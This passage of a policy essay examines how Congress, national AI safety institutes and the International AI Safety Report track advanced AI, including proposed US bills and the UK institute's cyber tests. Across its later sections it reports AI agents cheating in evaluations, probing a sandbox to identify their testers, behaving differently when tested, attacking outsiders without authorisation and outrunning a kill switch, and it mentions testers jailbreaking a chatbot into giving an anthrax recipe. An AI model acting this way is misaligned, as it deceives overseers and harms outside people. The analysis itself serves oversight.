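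The European Parliament's technology panel, STOA, relies heavily on outside researchers. In July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it published a study of deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or sound). Parliament did not vote on its position on the act until June 2023, nearly two years later. A long study can therefore be ready in time if the law takes longer. STOA's two-page "What if" notes are faster and more speculative. One from October 2023 considered what would follow if generative AI became conscious.

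ChatGPT was an easy test for all these offices because everybody noticed it. Their response times show how fast they can explain a famous event, but not much about whether they would spot an obscure one. None of them tests unreleased models, so they depend on published research, interviews and whatever companies choose to tell them.

### Three proposals for Congress

In 2026 Congress received three proposals for better advice on technology. The most ambitious is H.R. 10946, which five House members introduced on 29 October. It would amend the 1972 law to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. Under the main provisions, as reported by MeriTalk, a board of senators and representatives would again set priorities and approve major assessments. But any member or committee could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would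 have to reply within 14 calendar days. The bill would also explicitly require the office to scan the horizon for trends of national importance and inform Congress of them.

The other two are drafts by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it on biotechnology and security. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's existing team into law, guarantee its staff "complete research independence", and give it a scanning duty worded much like the one reported for H.R. 10946. It would also let the team's director start work without a request, under the comptroller general's rules, and allow classified briefings. These briefings matter for AI because much of the evidence on misuse is secret.

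The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a congressional science and technology adviser with a small office. The adviser would come from a six-person shortlist, with three people from the Congressional Research Service and three from GAO's team. The office would answer requests, hold monthly briefings and help committees recruit experts. The commission described it in a fact sheet as a hub that would direct questions to the right place and do its own research only when nobody else covered the subject. In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended an adviser with the same title, along with more resources for GAO and the research service, as an alternative to reopening the old office.

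| | H.R. 10946 | Tech FUTURES Act | Tech CONNECT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would do | Reopen the 1972 office under a new name | Write GAO's team into law | Create a science adviser's office |
| Who is in charge | Board of members from both chambers | Director chosen by the comptroller general | Adviser chosen by the Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore |
| Horizon scanning | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
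| Who can start work | Any member for quick help; the board approves major assessments | Any member or committee, or the director | Any member or committee |
| Deadline for replies | 14 days | None | None |
| Money | Not stated | $13.4 million a year | Not stated |

The designs differ most in who could interfere. Under H.R. 10946, a bipartisan board would hold power. The office would have to balance its formal assessments between the two parties' requests as far as practicable, and publish a yearly count. This responds to the old complaint that the original office served a few Democratic committee chairs. But the count could lead the office to accept a weak request because one party was behind.

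Under the FUTURES draft, the team's independence would depend on the comptroller general, who would appoint its director and staff. The draft would at least make the team harder to abolish quietly, and it would require a separate line for the team in GAO's budget requests. The CONNECT draft looks the weakest on independence, because either chamber could remove the adviser by its own resolution, and the monthly briefings would include contributions from "leaders in technology industries". It also gives congressional leaders 90 days to carry out the paragraph on removing the adviser, when it evidently should refer to the one on appointing the adviser.

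### Could the new office keep up?

The 14-day reply would solve much of the old office's problem with speed. At the four-month doubling rate, agents' abilities grow by about 8% in two weeks, so a reply would describe nearly the same systems the member asked about. The one-year appointments in H.R. 10946 should also help, because engineers on leave from AI companies or universities know how current models behave, and regular turnover would keep that knowledge up to date. The office would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, because some of those engineers would expect to return to the companies they were assessing. The bill calls for measures to prevent or reduce such conflicts.

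However, the deadline would apply only once a member asked a question, so for scanning AI, the duty to scan matters more than the deadline. The same staff would have to do both jobs. GAO's 2027 budget request comes to about $270,000 per employee. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* put the most recent funding proposal for a revived office at $6 million, which would pay for about 22 people at GAO's costs. If each of the 535 voting members sent one question a year, the office would receive more than ten a week, on every technology from gene editing to fusion. A busy director would put off the scanning because only the replies would have a legal deadline.

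Congress could avoid this by putting the scan on a schedule too, such as a short bulletin every month, and by reserving some staff for it. Even four or five people could follow the eight AI subjects at a shallow level, but not if they also had to respond to congressional requests.

Access is a harder problem than speed. H.R. 10946 would amend the 1972 law rather than replace it. If the board's subpoena power and the ban on laboratories stay as they are, the office would still depend on testers in the executive branch, which Congress is supposed to oversee. GAO's team has the same problem. The FUTURES draft adds AI experts and a fellowship programme but no new right to information from companies.

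### Would members use it?

Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigns for the revival and keeps the old office's archive, thinks speed and expertise are easier to achieve than demand from members. In the federation's *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), she argued that the old office closed because too few members ever used it. By her account, it took most of a decade to earn trust. Board members had their own aides working inside the office in the early years, and the board fixed this by no longer involving itself in hiring and choosing panels. By 1988 the Associated Press was calling the office nonpartisan in a headline. Using the terms of Cash and colleagues, she concluded that the office "earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience". She wants a new office to build demand from the start, so that members bring their questions early.

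The history of the closure supports her main point, but demand was low partly because the rules kept most members from ordering an assessment. H.R. 10946 removes that barrier for quick questions, and AI has probably raised demand for quick answers. Representative Sean Casten, one of the sponsors, said in their press release (2026) that he could judge energy technologies but could not claim the same expertise on cybersecurity. In the federation's *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn described lobbyists for AI companies offering draft bills around Congress. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A member who receives such a bill needs to know within days whether the threshold is sensible.

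The more an office depends on members' requests, though, the more its agenda follows what they already worry about, as the old office's did from the 1970s. This limits its ability to scan for new issues. TAB's short profiles suggest a way to both scan broadly and serve members, because they bring unrequested findings to members and let them choose what to pursue.

The other objection is that Congress would be paying twice for the same work. The federation's *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* replies that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes, that the Congressional Research Service must cover every subject before Congress, and that only the new office would combine fast answers on new technology with deep studies. This is a fair description of most of GAO, but the GAO team set up in 2019 already writes both short briefs and long assessments.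 H.R. 10946 would require the office to coordinate with GAO and the research service, but if Congress passed both that bill and the FUTURES Act, it would have two offices with almost the same scanning duties.

Two scanning teams might still be worth having, because the second would notice some things the first missed, and members of Congress would have somewhere to turn if a hostile comptroller general silenced GAO's team. A second team would be harder to justify for long studies, since Congress could get more of them by giving GAO's existing team more money. The cheapest improvement is probably the FUTURES Act's scanning duty, because the staff are already there. Its $13.4 million a year would pay for about 50 people at GAO's average cost, well short of the 140 the team once planned for, so appropriators would have to treat the figure as a minimum.

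### Prospects after the midterms

H.R. 10946 will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and they had only about two months to do so when it was introduced. Mark Takano, its lead sponsor, has proposed similar bills since 2019. According to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), his 2023 version had 11 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans, and it never left the House Administration Committee. The new bill has one Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California. Tillis, the Republican senator who backed a revival in 2023, is leaving the Senate.

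Democratic control should help, since four of the five sponsors are Democrats, but is no guarantee, because Democrats also controlled the House when Takano introduced his 2019 and 2022 bills. The FUTURES and CONNECT drafts are further behind. In July 2026 the biotechnology commission was still inviting members to sponsor the CONNECT Act.

Congress may settle the office's future in a spending bill before it passes any of these bills, since it could still reopen the office under the 1972 law by funding it. Lawmakers will probably pass another stopgap in December, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, and the White House has suggested one that runs to 31 March. Stopgaps normally fund only existing programmes, so under such a measure GAO's team would keep working, but a revived office would have no money until spring at the earliest.

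## What can national AI safety institutes see that other bodies cannot?

An AI safety institute can run its own experiments on a model before the developer releases it, which no legislative office can do. Britain announced the first institute in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, and several other governments followed. Britain's is among the largest and publishes about one article a week, so it offers the best evidence of what an institute can notice and how soon.

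### Staff, money and access

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. Sunak later said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (quoted in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Star, 2026, a reprint of a New York Times article).

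The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In June 2026 it had about 200 staff, according to its job advertisement *Director AISI*, and more than 100 of them did technical work. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Below the most senior level, staff earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies to work there.

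The AI Security Institute says on its website that it receives £66 million a year and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. At the exchange rate in The Star's article, £66 million is about $88 million, more than six times what the FUTURES Act would give GAO's technology team. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

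Companies voluntarily let the AI Security Institute test their models. The institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot demand a model or delay a release. In September 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind and announced a collaboration with Microsoft.

A developer typically gives the testers a connection to one version of a model (a checkpoint), sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from those the public will get. The testers often cannot train the model further, although further training is one way to draw out abilities it does not normally show. It is less clear how much they learn about how the model was built. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information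 about how companies train the top models. Both could be true if companies share their general methods and keep the details secret.

Nobody could test every model this thoroughly. In 2024 the AI Security Institute gave several reasons for testing a model: it had beaten the previous best on general benchmarks, its developer had changed it significantly after release, or outside research had found ways to get better performance from it. This resembles Etzioni's two cameras, with general benchmarks as the wide-angle one.

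Some close-up work tests a model's safeguards. The Times reporter watched four experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it supplied a recipe. Other studies measure how much a model helps people. In one, people without scientific training tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

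### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its results six days after the announcement.

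The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* began with "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute sorts these into four levels, and the top one, expert, normally requires a person with at least ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. The institute reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

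Each of these challenges tests one skill, while a real intruder has to use many in sequence. A model that had one try at each of 32 steps, and succeeded at 73% of them on average, would complete the whole chain less than once in 20,000 attempts. This calculation is far too pessimistic, because many steps in a real attack are easier than an expert challenge and an agent can retry when something fails. But it shows why a high score on isolated tasks is weak evidence of how a model would perform in a long attack.

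The institute therefore built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network for a model to attack. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

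The testers allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker with more money might have done better. The model failed on the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so we can learn little from the failure about its skill with industrial equipment.

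The testers concluded that Mythos Preview, once it had access to a network, could attack at least small, weakly defended businesses by itself. They could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended organisation, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. They advised businesses to update their software promptly, control access and keep proper logs.

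In May the institute published results for a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. If both checkpoints had a 45% chance on each attempt, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement because the earlier checkpoint never completed it. The public would consider both checkpoints the same model, so a test of one checkpoint can go out of date before the developer announces anything new.

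The institute still published quickly, six days after the announcement. At the four-month doubling rate, agents' abilities grow by only about 3.5% in that time. The work may have taken longer than six days, since testing may have begun before the announcement. Without the institute's results, everyone outside the United States government would have had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own account of the model.

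In May the institute also warned of a "critical window" for strengthening defences. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. The simulated attacks did not predict this event, but anyone who had followed the advice to prepare for rapid security updates would have been better placed.

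### The Trends Report as a scan

A test of one model gives only a narrow view of advanced AI. The AI Security Institute has come closest to a broad view in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, which combines two years of tests on more than 30 models. Until then, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

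Most of the trends were steep. In late 2023 the best models almost never finished a software task that would take a person an hour, and by mid-2025 they finished one more than 40% of the time. The institute also tests skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet without permission, such as passing a bank's identity checks or renting computers. In early 2023 the best model succeeded at under 5% of these tests, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were better at the early stages, such as obtaining money, than at installing a copy and keeping it running.

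An expert needed ten minutes to find a method that reliably defeated one model's protections against biological misuse, while the same job took more than seven hours for a model released six months later. But the testers found such a method for every system they tried, and more capable models were not consistently harder to trick.

Some of the findings were weak signals in the strict sense. Staff examined more than 1,000 public software connectors that let AI agents use financial tools, and found that new ones increasingly allowed agents to carry out transactions themselves, with the sharpest rise between June and July 2025. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so daily. When a popular companion chatbot went offline, posts in an online forum about it rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many users described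 symptoms of withdrawal. A horizon scanner should pick up developments like these, which required no ministerial decision at the time.

The report has weaknesses as a regular scan. It does not name the models, so a reader cannot tell which developer has the weak safeguards. The institute also cautioned that the report was neither a forecast nor a full review of the research. The institute promised "regular editions" but had listed no second edition among its publications by late November 2026.

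The institute filled the gap with about 40 shorter posts between February and October 2026. In July, for example, it estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A specialist who read every post would be well informed, but a minister would need someone to put them together, as a second edition would.

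### A doubling time that kept shrinking

The institute applies METR's time-horizon method to hacking. It has timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate. The institute then fits an exponential curve through the horizons of the best models at each date.

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8 times a year. The Trends Report used this figure and called it an upper bound. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the institute published in May, leaves open whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster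 trend.

Some of the change between the first two estimates may reflect the choice of period. The Trends Report describes growth from early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure starts in late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason step by step. But the later figure is fairly robust. Leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks, collected independently with different tests, give 4.2 months.

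The tests are now the bigger problem. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The testers limit each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because models without a limit succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps the results comparable but makes every model look weaker than it is. When the institute later tried different limits on seven benchmarks, success rates rose by up to 25%, according to The Decoder, and newer models gained the most. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* adds that a higher limit changes how fast frontier models seem to improve.

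The institute's staff had the 4.7-month figure in February, but the public did not get it until May. In the meantime, anyone outside the institute who relied on the Trends Report was planning for growth about half as fast as the institute's best estimate.

### What testers find by accident

The institute has recorded several problems that only close examination reveals. In July 2026 its testers reported finding models cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations. In April they had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from everything else. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

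Nobody could have learned these things from a benchmark score. They also matter to a scanner because a model that knows it is being tested may behave differently. For the Trends Report, the institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of models deliberately doing badly. It found no model reasoning openly about such a plan, but in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. The institute acknowledged that the search could have missed a model that hid its reasoning.

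Close-up testing also carries risks. In July 2026, agents in the institute's own live-internet tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In September 2026, the institute found that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Inside government, and dependent on companies

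The institute is not independent of the British government. Its leaders are civil servants, the government provides all its funding, and Parliament has not passed a law setting out its duties or protecting its right to publish. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

This closeness gives the institute influence. On 29 November 2026 its two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks, and the institute published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham told a parliamentary committee that, based on his talks with the institute and AI companies, the world could be nearing a point where developing AI needs little or no human involvement. Few outside advisers could get a prime minister to repeat their concerns so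 quickly. But according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute published the letter because Burnham asked it to, and a prime minister who disliked the message could have kept it private.

Its independence from companies is harder to judge. The new director's duties in the June job advertisement included securing developers' cooperation "while maintaining independence and public trust", and these aims can conflict. Companies choose when to give access and to which checkpoint, and the two Mythos Preview results show how much that choice can matter. The institute also tells companies about the weaknesses it finds so that they can fix them. This helps safety but makes the institute something of a partner to the companies.

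Many of the UK AI Security Institute's staff used to work for the companies they test. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in May 2026, so selling to avoid a conflict of interest cost him a great deal of money.

There is little sign so far that dependence on companies has stopped the institute from publishing unfavourable findings about them. It named OpenAI's model when it published the finding about unauthorised attacks, and in October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during the institute's own testing. However, outsiders can see only what the institute publishes, and it says much of its early work went only to officials and companies. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute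 as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

A legal right of access would remove the most obvious pressure. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and a panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to risks. The British institute has more testing experience but would have no legal remedy if a developer stopped cooperating.

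### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the announcement carried by the defence trade association ADS, *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's research agenda followed in May, and techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes the institute's mission as understanding the most serious risks and building evidence for policymakers.

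The change narrowed the institute's work less than the name suggests. Staff later published studies of how chatbots change people's political opinions, how users become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and whether chatbots say they are machines when asked. But ministers had shown that they could redefine the institute's subject in a speech.

The American institute changed more. It began within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Late that year, it and the British institute jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It remained responsible for testing models for national security risks, and also took on assessing foreign AI systems and opposing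 foreign rules it considers burdensome for American companies.

The centre will receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of the British institute's yearly funding, although most of the leading developers are American. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The centre could supply such a body with measurements of particular models, but it is currently too small to scan the whole field.

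The American institute's place in the Commerce Department creates a conflict of interest, because the department exists partly to promote American business. In July 2026 the American and British institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability. That result suited the American government, but the British institute's participation makes it easier to trust. Open models such as Kimi K3 also have the advantage that testers can download them without the developer's permission.

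### What the institutes leave out

The British institute covers some of a scanner's eight subjects well and others hardly at all.

| Subject | What the British institute publishes |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Frequent tests, mainly in cyber security, chemistry, biology and autonomy |
| Compute and money | No regular work |
| Deployment | Surveys of users and a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents |
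| Incidents | Accounts of failures in its own tests |
| Misuse | Frequent tests, and work on fraud and child abuse images |
| Labour | A pilot study of productivity at work |
| State competition | Comparisons of open models, several of them Chinese, with closed ones |
| Behaviour of developers | Tests of safeguards, but no regular record of whether companies keep their promises |

The Trends Report excludes "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The institute's published examples of its research areas also omit concentration of power. It studies whether AI systems could escape human control but has no comparable programme on whether a few people could use AI to control everyone else. It has done little work on long-run trajectories, although in 2025 it interviewed experts about what still prevents AI from automating most intellectual work.

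The institute defends its narrow remit by arguing that its researchers combine technical testing with the analysis of real-world risks, so they should study effects closely tied to what models can do. This argument is persuasive up to a point. Many economists can study hiring, but very few people can run a 32-step attack simulation on an unreleased model, so asking testers to study job statistics takes them away from work that few others can do.

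A narrow remit also protects the institute. To study concentration of power properly, it would have to investigate the companies that give it access and the government that funds it. Reporting that either had become too powerful would put its work at risk, and few people would be convinced if it reported that neither had. An outside body would be better placed to do this research.

The argument for specialisation depends on other bodies covering the rest, which is partly happening in Britain. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industry. The institute also houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

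A test showing that AI agents can complete longer software tasks is evidence about jobs for young programmers as well as about hacking. If the testers write only for security officials, economists may not hear about the result until employment has changed.

### Other countries and the international network

Institutes elsewhere vary so much that their shared name is misleading. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside an information technology agency, with many ministries involved, and the institute soon published guides to evaluating AI systems and testing their defences. This arrangement suits a body that helps companies follow good practice, but the institute needs consensus among ministries before it can raise an awkward subject.

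South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within a state-funded electronics research centre. The country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis. A Korean minister who wanted to change its purpose would therefore face an obstacle that Kyle and Lutnick did not.

India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub that divides research among universities and other partners. This could give it a wide view and reveal harms in Indian languages that British or American testers would miss. But scattered academic teams are poorly suited to testing an unreleased model in a few days under strict secrecy.

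China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025 and links existing universities and state-backed research institutes. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but they cannot be sure whether they are hearing from the researchers or from the state.

In 2024, ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union, formed an international network of institutes. India and China were not among them. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like the British and American institutes, it has dropped the word "safety" from its name.

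Joint tests by national institutes show both the value and the limits of cooperation. In an exercise published in July 2025, Singapore's institute led work on whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain's AI Security Institute led work on cyber security. The members used public benchmarks and tested both open and closed models. The British institute said the main aim was to understand problems of method, and that the models' scores mattered less. Earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly alter the results.

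This groundwork is useful because if Japanese and British testers got different scores for the same agent because one had allowed it more attempts, neither government could use the other's findings. Members continued working on common practices at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. But a network that concentrates on testing methods cannot give its members early warning, and members without their own access to unreleased models still depend on what the British and Americans choose to share.

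Countries have cooperated most closely in pairs. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to share research findings and access to models, and the British institute has since reached narrower understandings with Australia and Germany. In November 2026 Burnham went further and offered the institute's expertise to other countries to help them make frontier models safe. Smaller countries would gain a lot, since few of them could afford £66 million a year or persuade Anthropic to hand over an unreleased model. They would also depend on a British government department to share its findings, including those about developers whose investment Britain hopes to attract.

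## What does the International AI Safety Report offer as a regular scan?

The International AI Safety Report is a free survey of published research on what advanced AI can do, how it could cause harm and how people might prevent that harm. Governments can read it even if they cannot test models themselves. The report began at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a shared account of the science. Britain, the host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it.

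According to a UK government press release, British officials drew on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for the project's guiding principles. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is one of its main features, but the officials gave no government that power over the AI report.

### From draft to release

Bengio decides the report's scope, chooses its writers and settles the final wording, under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of more than 30 people wrote the latest edition. The team works from existing research, and outside specialists check early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then send a full draft to three sets of reviewers: an Expert Advisory Panel nominated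 by governments and international bodies, a group of senior scientists, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers adopt the comments they think appropriate. Counting advisers and panel members, more than 100 experts contributed.

Governments can object to findings through the panel, but they cannot remove them. The 2024 rules, which Britain wrote for the first report, require the panel to meet at least twice for each report and to see a near-final version. The chair and the secretariat try to reach agreement among the members. If they can't, the chair decides, and members who still disagree may have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

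The British government can also exert influence through the report's secretariat. Of the 14 people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition, nine worked at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat collects the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the chair on whom to recruit as writers. As chair, Bengio can overrule the secretariat, but its staff handle the text more often than any panel member does, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that had ever affected a finding.

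### Release dates and the age of the evidence

The project has released five documents since 2024.

| Document | Released | Evidence runs to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Probably spring 2024 | Probably under 15 weeks |
| First edition | 29 January 2025 | 5 December 2024 | 55 days |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | August 2025 or later | Three months at most |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
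| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | End of November 2025 | 65 days |

The 15-week figure is an upper estimate. It counts from the day Britain published the rules and assumes the writers were still gathering evidence then. The figures for the two full editions are firmer. Both appeared about two months after their evidence ended, which is very quick for documents of this size; the second runs to about 220 pages. Still, at the four-month doubling rate, agents' time horizon grows by about 45% in 65 days. The gap mattered for the first edition, because OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model 15 days after the writers had finished, and Bengio had to add a note about them.

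A bigger problem is that the report comes out only once a year. By October 2025, the evidence in the first edition was ten months old. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that AI was moving too quickly for a yearly publication, with significant changes sometimes coming within weeks. For example, the best models correctly answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. That update covered capabilities and their implications for risks, and the second, about six weeks later, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

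Both Key Updates came out in the four months before the second edition, and none seems to have come out since. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a page last revised in June 2026, describes that document as the second of two. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, which covered a launch at a Kenyan university in September, still presented the February edition as news. By the end of November 2026 the edition's evidence was a year old, long enough for the time horizon to have grown eightfold if it doubled every four months. The Key Updates were a sensible remedy for the report's slowness, but they apparently stopped in the year when governments most needed them.

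### What the 2026 edition says

Bengio and colleagues found that AI had kept improving, especially in mathematics, programming and working without supervision, but that its abilities remained "jagged". The best systems, for example, reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

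In the launch press release on PR Newswire, Bengio's office instead mentioned tasks of "multiple hours". Both claims are probably right, because agents can finish longer tasks, but less reliably. The first Key Update had put the length of tasks that agents complete half the time at over two hours. But an official who read only the press release would overestimate what she could safely hand over to an agent.

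The International AI Safety Report describes several possible paths for AI progress to 2030 instead of committing to one forecast. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. This edition draws on four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters.

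Even the middle possibility, in which the current rate continues, covers a wide range. Growth from ten minutes to thirty in a year means a doubling every 7.6 months, which would turn half an hour at the start of December 2025 into about 44 hours by January 2030, slightly more than a working week. If the doubling time is instead 4.2 months, as the British institute later estimated from METR's data, the figure for January 2030 is about 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks. A ministry would prepare for a useful assistant in the first case, but would have to think about replacing whole teams in the second.

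The International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose that risk but were improving in relevant areas. It also warned that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

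### How four of its findings held up

The projection for long tasks looks too cautious. Forecasters had expected that, if the pace of progress held, AI would by 2030 complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview already had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. That figure is for a 50% success rate, so the forecast has not come true if it meant dependable work, but it still looks likely to do so well before 2030.

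On cyberattacks, the International AI Safety Report got the direction right. It reported that an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI, and that nobody knew whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It did not convey how soon governments would feel obliged to step in. It describes risk management as largely voluntary and notes that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. By July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the US government had asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities, and OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners.

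The statement about loss of control is now the most out of date. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government agency, the first known attack of its kind on a government body according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. On 20 September an automatic kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). That month Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN scientific panel on AI, said that the three conditions for loss of control had come together over the summer "in a real system, not a laboratory" (quoted in the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*).

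These events did not strictly disprove the February statement, because people regained control and some of the models involved did not exist when the report was finished. The failed kill switch comes much closer to meeting the UN panel's looser definition, under which control is lost when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Still, a minister who read in February that current systems could not pose the risk had little reason to ask that spring whether her own department could cope with an intruding agent.

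The edition's best early warning was about tests. It warned that a model that cheats could hide its abilities. In July the British institute reported widespread cheating in its tests, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a test. The concern about cheating was justified, but that summer cheating also led agents to attack outsiders.

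### How widely it looks

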